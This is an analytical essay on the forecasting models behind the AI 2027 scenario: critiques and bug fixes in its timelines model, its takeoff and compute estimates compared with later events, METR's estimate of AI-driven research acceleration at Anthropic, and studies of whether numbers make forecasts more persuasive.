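| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Rough total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

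Only the gaps for longer tasks and for speed and cost are supported by much data. For work without feedback, Lifland made several rough guesses, had OpenAI's o3-mini combine them into a range of 0.8 to 45 months, and adopted the range because it seemed about right. He still gave the gap-based method more weight because it explicitly includes gaps that a longer time horizon might hide.

| Median date, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
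|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 | 2027 | Not used |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| After allowing for factors outside both methods | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

All three final forecasts were later than the date in the story. The authors defend March 2027 on the grounds that it falls in the single most likely year. When a distribution has a long tail, its median can be later than its most likely year. For example, if a forecaster gives 10 per cent to 2026, 25 per cent to 2027, 14 per cent to 2028, 10 per cent to 2029 and the rest to later years, 2027 is the most likely year but the median is 2029. The website's front page has had a note explaining this since November 2025, after many readers had taken 2027 for the group's central estimate.

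### Why the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast and its code. The main finding concerns the option in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

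As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never passes 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite. The limit is the first doubling time divided by the shrinkage per doubling, 4.5/0.1, and doesn't depend on today's horizon.

The table gives the months needed under both options, before the simulation's other adjustments. The last row starts from an absurdly low horizon.

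| Horizon today | Horizon needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 weeks of work | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years of work | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years of work | 234 | 45 |

Making today's AI 60 billion times worse in the model delays the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by 13 years if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles at a steady rate, but by only eight months if each doubling is faster than the last. When a Reddit user set the starting task length to 15 nanoseconds in the group's simulation, the median forecast moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

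The result depends heavily on how much shorter each doubling is than the one before. If each takes 15 per cent less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 30 months, in late 2027. At 5 per cent, it takes 90 months, until late 2032. The original simulation fixed this number at exactly 10 per cent, and the supplement gave little reason for that value. Lifland added a range in May 2025.

The AI 2027 forecasters replied that nobody should lower the starting horizon alone, because they think how easily AI doubles its horizon depends on how capable it already is. If doubling takes 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, and each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, then the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and the forecast would change enormously. This answers the nanosecond example, but the forecast date still depends on the current doubling time and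 the rate at which it shrinks, and the starting horizon gives no independent check on either.

Lifland's main argument for the shrinkage is that the skills of planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes help with long tasks of every kind, while short tasks each need their own piece of knowledge. An AI that can do a 100-year task would therefore need to learn little more for a 500-year task. With the 10 per cent figure, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes about 40 per cent less progress than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubts this, because AI learns from examples, and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

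METR's data could not settle the shape of the growth curve. titotal fitted two curves to the data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched it about equally well. One became infinite before 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months in 2030. The AI 2027 team liked this part of titotal's critique and agreed that many different curves fit the past data. Even so, they now think they gave accelerating growth too little weight. Lifland puts the chance of accelerating growth at about 90 per cent, though he told AXRP that the shape of the curve is one of the method's biggest weaknesses.

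### Other objections and what the authors conceded

| titotal's objection | The authors' response |
|---|---|
| The "exponential" option also accelerates, because the simulation adds AI's help with research | They clarified the label |
| Companies now release models sooner after training, which the supplement counted as evidence of acceleration although it can make progress look faster than it is | They removed the argument |
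| The RE-Bench curve in the write-up never enters the simulation, where the forecasters typed in their own dates | They clarified the text, defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement, and dropped RE-Bench from their next model |
| The model has too many settings for eleven data points | They disagreed, because they would otherwise have to adjust for the missing factors by hand |
| A graph on the website did not come from the model | They apologised and corrected it |

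The graph mattered because Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story in its final style, had posted it beside new METR results as mild support for the forecast. According to its caption, each doubling became 15 per cent easier, but the model used 10 per cent. The authors later found that their code had also shrunk the wrong quantity. They argued that the error had weakened their case, because the curve showed longer horizons in 2025 than the model typically did and so made new results look less impressive.

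titotal also ran the simulation backwards and found that it implied AI progress had become about two-thirds faster since 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3 to 30 per cent. The cause turned out to be a bug. The progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it, starts at 1.1 and reaches 8.5 in Lifland's median estimate for the superhuman coder. The code took the midpoint by multiplying the two and taking the square root, which gives 3.06. Lifland had meant to do this only to the part above 1:

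1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Fixing this alone moved the median by nine months. It also made the accelerating curve fit METR's past results much better, although the authors admit that they had not checked the fit before publishing and that the good fit was largely luck.

A second critic, Peter Johnson, found further problems, and the group paid each critic $500. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The group argues that 30 per cent still makes 2027 a serious possibility, which is fair. But the 27-month shift is three times as long as the story takes to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence.

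The error survived review partly because few people looked for it. The team estimated that the timelines model took about a twentieth as much effort as the story, and that almost no one who read the later drafts of the story also read the timelines write-up. The review was therefore a much better check on the plot than on the date.

### Takeoff from March 2027

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) started from the superhuman coder, the milestone where the timelines forecast ends. They assumed that it arrives in March 2027, as in the story, and estimated how long the next three milestones would take if people did all the research with a fixed supply of chips. They then divided those times by the progress multiplier.

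| Milestone | Human-only time to the next one | Progress multiplier | Median forecast | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, as good as the best person but faster | 19 years | 25 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, far better than any person | 95 years | 250 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
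| Superintelligence, far better at every mental task | – | 2,000 | April 2028 | December 2027 |

A reader can rebuild the schedule without the simulation. If the multiplier rises smoothly from a to b while AI does H years' worth of human research, the time in years is

H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the step from coder to researcher, this gives 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or about 0.4 years. The next two steps take 0.3 and 0.16 years. The three steps take about ten months in total, so 118 years of human research would finish in January 2028. The published median is a few months later, mostly because the estimates have long tails on the slow side. The 80 per cent range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

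The ten months follow directly from the multipliers. Halving all four would double the length of the takeoff, and the evidence for them is thin. For the superhuman AI researcher, the authors listed every way it might speed up the work and multiplied the effects together, which gave 417. They thought that was too high. Informal polls about how much researchers depend on compute, combined with the authors' own guesses, gave 26, and an earlier survey of five current or former employees of AI companies gave 24, so they chose 25.

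The step from 25 to 250 depends on a question the forecasters asked friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The question was how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as the best person, compared with everyone being average. The median of eight answers was about sixfold, with a factor of 3.25 due to judgement about which experiments to run. The superintelligent researcher is defined as two such jumps, each as large as the one from average to best, above the best human. Two jumps of 3.25 multiply to about 10, which gives the tenfold increase.

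Some numbers hardly affect the plot. In the story, the multiplier climbs to a million by 2035, but according to the supplement, events would go much the same if it stopped at 1,000. The figure for the superhuman coder matters far more because it determines how quickly the first and longest step happens.

The forecast takes March 2027 from the story, so it can't be evidence for that date. A reader also can't assume the same ten months for a coder that arrives in a later decade. Lifland told AXRP that an early superhuman coder would suggest that each advance takes relatively little compute and research, so the next steps would probably be quick too. By the same logic, a coder that arrives in 2035 should lead to a slower takeoff. The forecast also holds training compute fixed, whereas in the story OpenBrain keeps training its models on more compute throughout 2027, which may explain a little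 of the difference in dates.

The dates differ mainly because the group kept revising the forecast after it had fixed the story's dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland say so in a footnote, where they call the story's dates nearly as plausible as their medians. The four-month gap between December 2027 and April 2028 is tiny for a forecast whose range extends beyond 2100, but it shows that the group did not take the story's last date directly from the model. The project's overview page gives 2028 as the story's date for superintelligence, which matches the forecast better than the story itself.

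### What came first

Lifland's interview and Kokotajlo's earlier recollections in an online discussion give much the same picture of how the supplements influenced the story.

| Supplement | Its part in the story |
|---|---|
| Compute | The numbers went directly into the story, beginning with a version from early 2024 |
| Timelines | Mainly explained and checked a date that Kokotajlo had already chosen |
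| Takeoff | Helped to choose and space the milestones, and otherwise mainly explained the authors' reasoning |
| AI goals | Began as a list of hypotheses, from which the group chose one for the story |
| Security | Confirmed that the theft of a model was likely, and informed details such as cyberattacks |

The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI when the group began writing in 2024. He thought that AI was already good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had hardly begun to train it on those. He also knew of no benchmark that seemed likely to go past 2027 without AI reaching the top score. A crude early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps model also contributed to the estimate. The published forecast depends heavily on METR's time horizons, which came out only shortly before the story.

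The group reconsidered the story once, after the timelines work and some new evidence moved Kokotajlo's median to 2028. They considered moving the story by a year but left it alone because rewriting would have taken a lot of time and would not have changed the story's implications. They recorded the new median in a footnote. In the terms used for environmental scenarios, they published the conflict between the story and the forecast. The British energy consortium instead resolved the conflict between its storylines and numbers by changing the numbers.

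Kokotajlo has also said that the group would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. This was a weak check because the forecasters set the doubling time, the shrinkage and the required horizon by judgement, so the model was unlikely to rule out a year they already found plausible. A stronger test would have used settings from people who expected a much later date. The FutureSearch forecasters came closest, with a median of 2033, and the group published their result beside its own.

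In December 2025 the group added a disclaimer to both supplements that the forecasts rely substantially on "intuitive judgment". The AI Futures Model, which replaced them, is easier for outsiders to test.

### AI 2040

AI Futures Project's next long scenario, *AI 2040*, uses numbers for a different purpose, because it recommends what governments should do. In it, the US and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that both sides comply, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander calls the scenario "a wish list".

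The 2030 date is a forecast, so evidence about AI progress can count for or against it. The 2040 date is a goal, like the 1.5 °C limit in Shell's Horizon, and is better judged by whether the agreement could last that long.

According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, under the plan the economy roughly doubles every year even during the slowdown, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The AI Futures Model could not have produced these two figures because it leaves out the wider economy, so readers can't check them without knowing what else the group used.

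## How can an AI scenario's numbers be checked, and how have they held up?

AI 2027 is easier to check than AI 2040 because the AI Futures Project published the tables behind it. With simple arithmetic, readers can test whether the figures agree with one another and whether factories, power grids and investors could supply what the scenario requires. They can also compare the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 with events, since those dates have passed or nearly passed. Dean's compute forecast suits all three checks best because it has figures for every year and most of its early parts don't depend on the scenario's story.

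### Do the figures agree with each other?

Dean estimates that the leading company will be using 15 to 20 million H100e by December 2027, and that a data centre will need 550 watts for each H100e of that year's chips. Multiplying the two gives 8 to 11 gigawatts, which fits his figure of 10 gigawatts for the company. The table shows similar calculations for other figures in the forecast.

| Figure | Worked out from Dean's other numbers | Dean's stated figure |
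|---|---|---|
| Leading company's power, end of 2027 | 8–11 GW | 10 GW |
| H100e produced in 2027 | 25 million chips × 2.4 = 60 million | 60 million |
| Power for all AI, end of 2027 | 29 GW for older chips + 33 GW for new ones = 62 GW | 62 GW |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2025 | $12.5 billion | $16 billion |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2026 | $30 billion | $40 billion |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2027 | $20 + 25 + 30 + 45 billion = $120 billion | $100 billion |

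The first three rows match because Dean calculated the power from the chips, so a mismatch would only have revealed an error in his spreadsheet. The last three rows compare two tables in the same forecast, which give different costs for the same company. The difference affects little in the story, because the plot depends on chips rather than spending.

Spending on buildings looks more doubtful. Dean puts hardware at $15,000 per H100e in 2027, or $900 billion for that year's 60 million. His total for data-centre spending is $1 trillion, which leaves $100 billion for buildings, cooling and power equipment. AI's power use grows by 33 gigawatts that year, so this is about $3 billion per gigawatt. The same calculation for 2025 gives about $21 billion per gigawatt. Rounding probably explains some of the drop but not all of it. At the 2025 rate, total data-centre spending in 2027 would be nearer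 $1.6 trillion.

### Could the world supply it?

A scenario's figures can be consistent with each other and still require more than the world can provide. Dean's forecast has the supply of chip packaging and fast memory doubling every year, faster than their makers had planned. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, had announced that its packaging capacity would grow 1.6-fold a year. SK Hynix, the largest maker of the memory, expected demand to grow at the same rate. If both grew only that fast, and Dean's allowance for harder manufacturing stayed the same, factories would produce about 13 million H100-sized chips in 2027, roughly half his figure.

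So far Dean's optimism about supply looks justified, and his forecast even looks a little low. He forecasts that production will grow about 2.2 times a year, but Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. According to You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Dean estimated that the whole world produced the same amount in 2023.

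The next possible limit is the supply of silicon wafers, the discs from which factories cut chips. In 2023 AI chips took up at most 3 per cent of TSMC's two most advanced production lines. An eightfold increase by 2027 would take about a quarter of that capacity. Beyond 2027 Dean expected wafers to become the limit and the growth in chip output to fall from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25. His projections stop just before he expected growth to slow, so anyone extending them to a story set in 2030 would need to account for the slowdown.

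Chips also have to be installed in data centres, but Dean counted them as available in the year they were made. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in 2025 that installing them took about three months, though it later cut this to weeks. When the stock grows 2.25 times a year, a three-month wait reduces the number of chips in use by 18 per cent, so 100 million becomes about 82 million. A six-month wait reduces it to 67 million.

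Dean calculated how much electricity AI would need but did not model whether it could be delivered on time. He expected AI to use 50 gigawatts in the US by the end of 2027, less than 4 per cent of the 1,350 gigawatts he gave for total US generating capacity. But he expected total capacity to grow by only 70 gigawatts from its 2025 level, while AI's use would grow by at least 40. More than half of the new capacity would have to go to AI, or other users would have to give up some of theirs. Company plans are at least on the same scale. OpenAI's internal forecast for its own data centres in 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts.

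Money may be the hardest limit after 2027. Josh You calculates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that investment in AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. The leading companies have been growing faster than the industry, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. If the top two have 20 per cent of the world's compute and their share grows by a third each year, it will double in about two and a half years and reach 80 per cent in five.

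Once the leading companies can no longer gain share, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. In Dean's figures, that would cut the leading company's growth from 3.4 times a year to 2.25 times, or from 0.53 orders of magnitude to 0.35. By You's estimate, keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling investment every year. Three doublings from $1 trillion in 2027 would take investment to $8 trillion in 2030, which is conceivable only if AI has sped up the whole economy by then. If a scenario assumes this speedup, its compute forecast depends on events in the story.

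Demand did not limit AI's growth, at least in 2026. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and the price of renting chips had risen by about 30 per cent by May.

### The forecast against events

The table compares Dean's figures, published in April 2025, with later estimates. Most of the later estimates come from Epoch AI, which relies partly on the companies' disclosures.

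| Figure | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in the world, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold, about 16 million running |
| Leading company's compute, around the end of 2025 | 1.6 million H100e | 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's power, around the end of 2025 | About 1.4 GW | 1.9 GW (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion (OpenAI) |
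| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Growth in the world's AI chips during 2026 | 2.2 times | About 3 times, if 2025's pace continued |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
| AI data-centre spending, 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $50 billion | Nearly $45 billion by May (Anthropic) |

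Several of these pairs don't measure quite the same thing. Dean added up the chips produced, so his 18 million is closer in meaning to the 20 million sold than to the 16 million running. He used OpenAI to illustrate the leading company, but Anthropic's revenue grew much faster in early 2026. Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so a company that triples its sales during a year earns far less that year than its annualised figure at the end of it. Dean put OpenAI's actual 2025 revenue at $14 billion.

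Epoch AI counts the computing power a company uses, most of which it rents. The figure for OpenAI leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and including them might add a quarter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) measures computing power in H100e, which compares chips by how many 8-bit operations they can do, while Dean's table of chips lists 16-bit operations. An H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. Nesov gives a ratio of 4.4 for Nvidia's Rubin chips, which would make each Rubin count for 2.2 times as many H100e by the 8-bit method as by the 16-bit method. Comparisons for 2027 will have to adjust for this difference.

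OpenAI's power and compute figures aren't independent of each other, either, because You calculated the 1.7 million H100e from the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI disclosed, assuming a mix of chips. That works out to about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, a third more than Dean's average for that year. At that rate, 10 gigawatts would run only about 9 million H100e, though newer chips should use less power per H100e.

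Dean's forecast of the world's chips came close because two errors cancelled out: its starting point was too high and its growth rate too low. Dean started from 8.5 million H100e and expected the stock to little more than double in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled, which means that it started the year at about 7 million. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth since 2022 at about 3.3 times a year. If the stock keeps tripling each year, it will reach about 60 million at the end of 2026, 50% more than Dean forecast, and pass Dean's 100 million around the middle of 2027.

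Revenue also departed from the forecast. Dean expected the leading company's growth to slow slightly, from 3.5 times in 2025 to 3.2 times in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026.

Chips and money have matched or exceeded the forecast, but these are inputs and sales, and the story is about what AI can do.

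### The authors' own score

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means the quantity moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. In February they put the overall pace at about 0.65. They thought most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. For example, agents that order food or book travel appeared in 2025 and struggled to find users, as the story predicted.

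Dividing the story's time to an event by the pace of progress gives a new date for that event. The story moves from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, that becomes 32 to 49 months, or December 2027 to May 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

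The individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the story had AI's score rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5 per cent, which is about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story. METR's time horizons moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve on the group's graph.

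The overall score also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped similar predictions first, which they thought was fairer, and got 58 to 66 per cent. Averaging every prediction separately gave 75 per cent, and the median was 84 per cent.

In July the group raised the estimate to about 75 per cent, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August gave a range of 70 to 90. The rise is hard to interpret, because by August the group had dropped some of the old predictions from the average, including one of the worst misses, the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The group acknowledged other misses. It found no sign of the story's "China Wakes Up" episode, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, and said its biggest error was about how much AI would matter to the public.

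A writer on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the group's own estimate, the speed-up that AI gives to software research was only 17 per cent of what it had predicted. One of the scorers replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. That reply has some weight, since customers pay for useful work, but the research speed-up that the critic pointed to matters most to the story, because everything after March 2027 follows from AI speeding up AI research. The 17 per cent figure is so low partly because the group lowered its estimate of how large the speed-up was in early 2025.

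### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Three months later, that number looked very different. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in compute did not explain the change, and the team tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

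*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published five days after METR's report, converted this to a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Compounding is one way to get that figure, since 80 per cent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The table applies the same calculation to other values in METR's evidence.

| Overall acceleration | Where it comes from | Part due to AI, at 80 per cent |
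|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end of METR's range | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | Result when the analysis includes other companies' models | 1.3 |
| 2 | METR's central estimate | 1.7 |
| 3 | High end of METR's range | 2.4 |

A speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress is not comparable with the story's multiplier of 1.5 for early 2026, which applies only to software. An overall speed-up takes a much larger one in software research, as Cotra (2026) explains for a full doubling in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Progress comes from both software and training compute, so if AI affects only software, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If researchers and experiments matter equally to software, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that, which Cotra puts at roughly 4 to 9 times. Because ideas get harder to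 find, keeping up the pace takes still more, perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

Outsiders can't repeat this audit the way they can repeat Dean's calculations. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see.

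### Behind the story and ahead of it

The group calculates that a 1.7-fold acceleration puts reality five months ahead of AI 2027. In the summer, it had said that reality was moving at about 75 per cent of the story's speed. Both can be true, mainly because one figure is an average over many months and the other is a current speed.

If progress runs at 60 per cent of the story's pace for nine months and then matches it for seven, the average over the 16 months is only 78 per cent. The change at Anthropic seems to have been abrupt. One version of the group's November calculation puts the acceleration due to AI at 1.2 in May 2026, so the part above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. It would have doubled about every three and a half months, and so would have looked negligible shortly before it mattered.

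The scores also cover different things. The 75 per cent combines benchmarks, revenue, valuations and compute across the industry, while METR studied one company and included models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and then returned to its earlier rate of progress, but the unreleased models make that hard to believe.

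The two findings do conflict, though, on the speed-up from AI itself. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made an AI company's engineers work twice as fast. Cotra's rough figure for researchers three months later is five times that. Even if the two measures differ and progress was quick, the August estimate was probably too low. Other forecasters also guessed too low. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

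### Running the model on the new evidence

The group's August forecasts had made this look very unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, without changing the model's equations or the ranges of its settings. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Requiring runs to match the 1.2 in May as well gives a later date, because it rules out those with the steepest growth.

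They also tried several simpler methods, which extend a recent trend and mostly ignore any further feedback from AI to research.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the software speed-up per point of general ability | July or December 2027 |
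| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, close to the story's date of August 2027. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The methods agree fairly well, but most draw on Anthropic's data, so a mistake in those figures would affect several rows at once.

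Filtering assumes that the model is right and that the world matches one of its rare fast runs, but a surprise this large is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose that a reader in August thought the model had an 80 per cent chance of being roughly right, and that a rival model would have given METR's finding a 40 per cent chance, compared with the first model's 4 per cent. After November the weights are 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 for the model and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for the rival, so the reader's confidence in the model should fall from 80 to 29 per cent. Confidence in anything its surviving runs show should fall too.

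The group looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion, and warned that the hurried post might contain errors. It also filtered on an acceleration due to AI of 1.7 as if METR had measured it exactly. The low end of METR's range is about 1.2, which would have been much less unlikely under the August model.

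## Do models make stories more believable than they deserve?

By November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasts were close to the dates in AI 2027. Most readers had read the story in 2025, when the timelines model behind it still contained errors whose correction later moved one forecaster's median by 27 months. The group reported almost a million visitors to its website in the first few weeks. The critic titotal, who exposed many of the errors, suggested that the story may have spread so far because it combined a compelling plot with research that looked rigorous.

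That explanation mixes three claims. The first is that numbers may make people trust a story more. The second is that people may trust it more than the numbers warrant, which is a stronger claim because a good model ought to raise trust. The third is that numbers may displace other views of the future.

### Do numbers raise trust?

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether people are impressed by a meaningless equation. He recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree and showed each the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among islanders in Australia's Torres Strait and the other about job seekers with criminal records. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

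| Participants' field | People | Extra points for the abstract with the equation | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −0.07 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | 0.19 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 0.31 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 0.60 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 0.22 |

The overall effect is small but hard to attribute to chance. Participants who had read over 100 research reports were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspects that mathematical training protects people from the effect, but he didn't test this directly. The result for scientists also has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so they may not be fully immune.

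Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported a similar effect for graphs in 2014. Tal describes their experiments in *Looks like science must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015). In one experiment, 61 people read that a new drug had cut the occurrence of colds from 87 to 47 per cent, and about half of them also saw a bar chart of the same figures. Those who saw the chart rated the drug's effectiveness at 6.83 out of 9, against 6.12 for the others. About 97 per cent of the chart group believed the drug would reduce illness, against 68 per cent of the others. Those percentages match 28 people out of 29 and 21 out of 31, so the gap amounts to about nine people.

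The result has not held up well. In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2017) ran four replications with 623 people in total. The text with a chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. The chart did seem to help people understand how well the drug worked, though only very slightly. It could have helped because the original text described the fall from 87 to 47 per cent as a drop of forty per cent, when it is 46 per cent, or 40 percentage points. Tal's own laboratory reported another success with 111 people, but FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only the failed attempt.

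Forecasts are closer to scenarios than drug advertisements are. In November 2021, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues asked 200 people to rate their trust in 16 charts of expected covid-19 deaths in the US (*Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, 2022). Some charts showed a single line, some showed between 2 and 15 forecasts from different research groups, and one showed a band labelled as a 95 per cent confidence interval. On a scale from 0 to 100, people trusted the band about 10 points more than the single line, and 18 to 36 points more than the charts with several forecasts. They trusted the chart with two disagreeing forecasts least. All the charts contained numbers, so the experiment suggests that readers respond to how tidy the numbers look.

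The nearest test for AI varied the date in a forecast. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave some of their 2,440 US participants a text in which experts predicted that AI could replace many kinds of workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group got no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for measures such as a universal basic income. The three groups with dates, combined, were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but they didn't want different policies. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry by itself, and UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports the researchers' guess that people found it more credible.

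If that guess is right, a near-future date given without a model can sound too extreme to believe. A model may then matter most to a story like AI 2027, whose date many people would otherwise dismiss. None of these experiments tested that. A direct test would give some readers the story alone, others the story with its forecasts, and others the story with forecasts that had altered results. If the last two groups believed the story equally, any persuasive effect would come from the presence of a model rather than its contents.

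### Do readers trust the numbers too much?

Padilla and colleagues came close to measuring this in a further experiment with 800 people. Everyone saw the same chart and band, but the caption gave the interval as 99, 95, 50 or 25 per cent. If the forecasters are right about their own uncertainty, the outcome falls outside a 25 per cent interval three times in four. People still gave the bands labelled 50 and 25 per cent high trust, and their ratings did not fall in proportion to the label. A reader could reasonably trust forecasters who admit to great uncertainty, so a high rating isn't always a mistake. But in the first experiment, people who saw the band or the single line were also worse at predicting whether deaths would rise or fall than people who saw most of the other charts. Deaths fell by 32 per cent over the next two weeks. That result comes from a single fortnight, and a different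 one might have favoured the simple charts.

AI 2027 is a clearer case of misreading, since many readers took its date for the group's central estimate. Even the people who commented on late drafts had mostly skipped the timelines write-up, and other readers probably read it even less. The supplements could therefore make the date more believable although few people checked them.

It is harder to say how much the models contributed to the story's success. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text, already had a large readership. The group gave an interview that 166,000 people watched, and a YouTube video about the story drew millions. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog ranks getting the ideas right first, and presenting them engagingly to a wide audience second. A well-told story about the end of the world might have spread without any appendices. titotal's explanation remains a plausible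 guess.

Evidence from 2026 makes 2027 look like a good guess, but it doesn't settle whether readers trusted the model too much, because METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic long after publication. Someone who in 2025 believed the date because of a curve with a mistake in its code may turn out to be right, but their reason was still poor.

People can also misunderstand what a number measures. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in November 2025 that the average expert in its survey gave a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. A critic on the EA Forum objected to presenting the survey's answers as probabilities without considering how the question was worded and framed.

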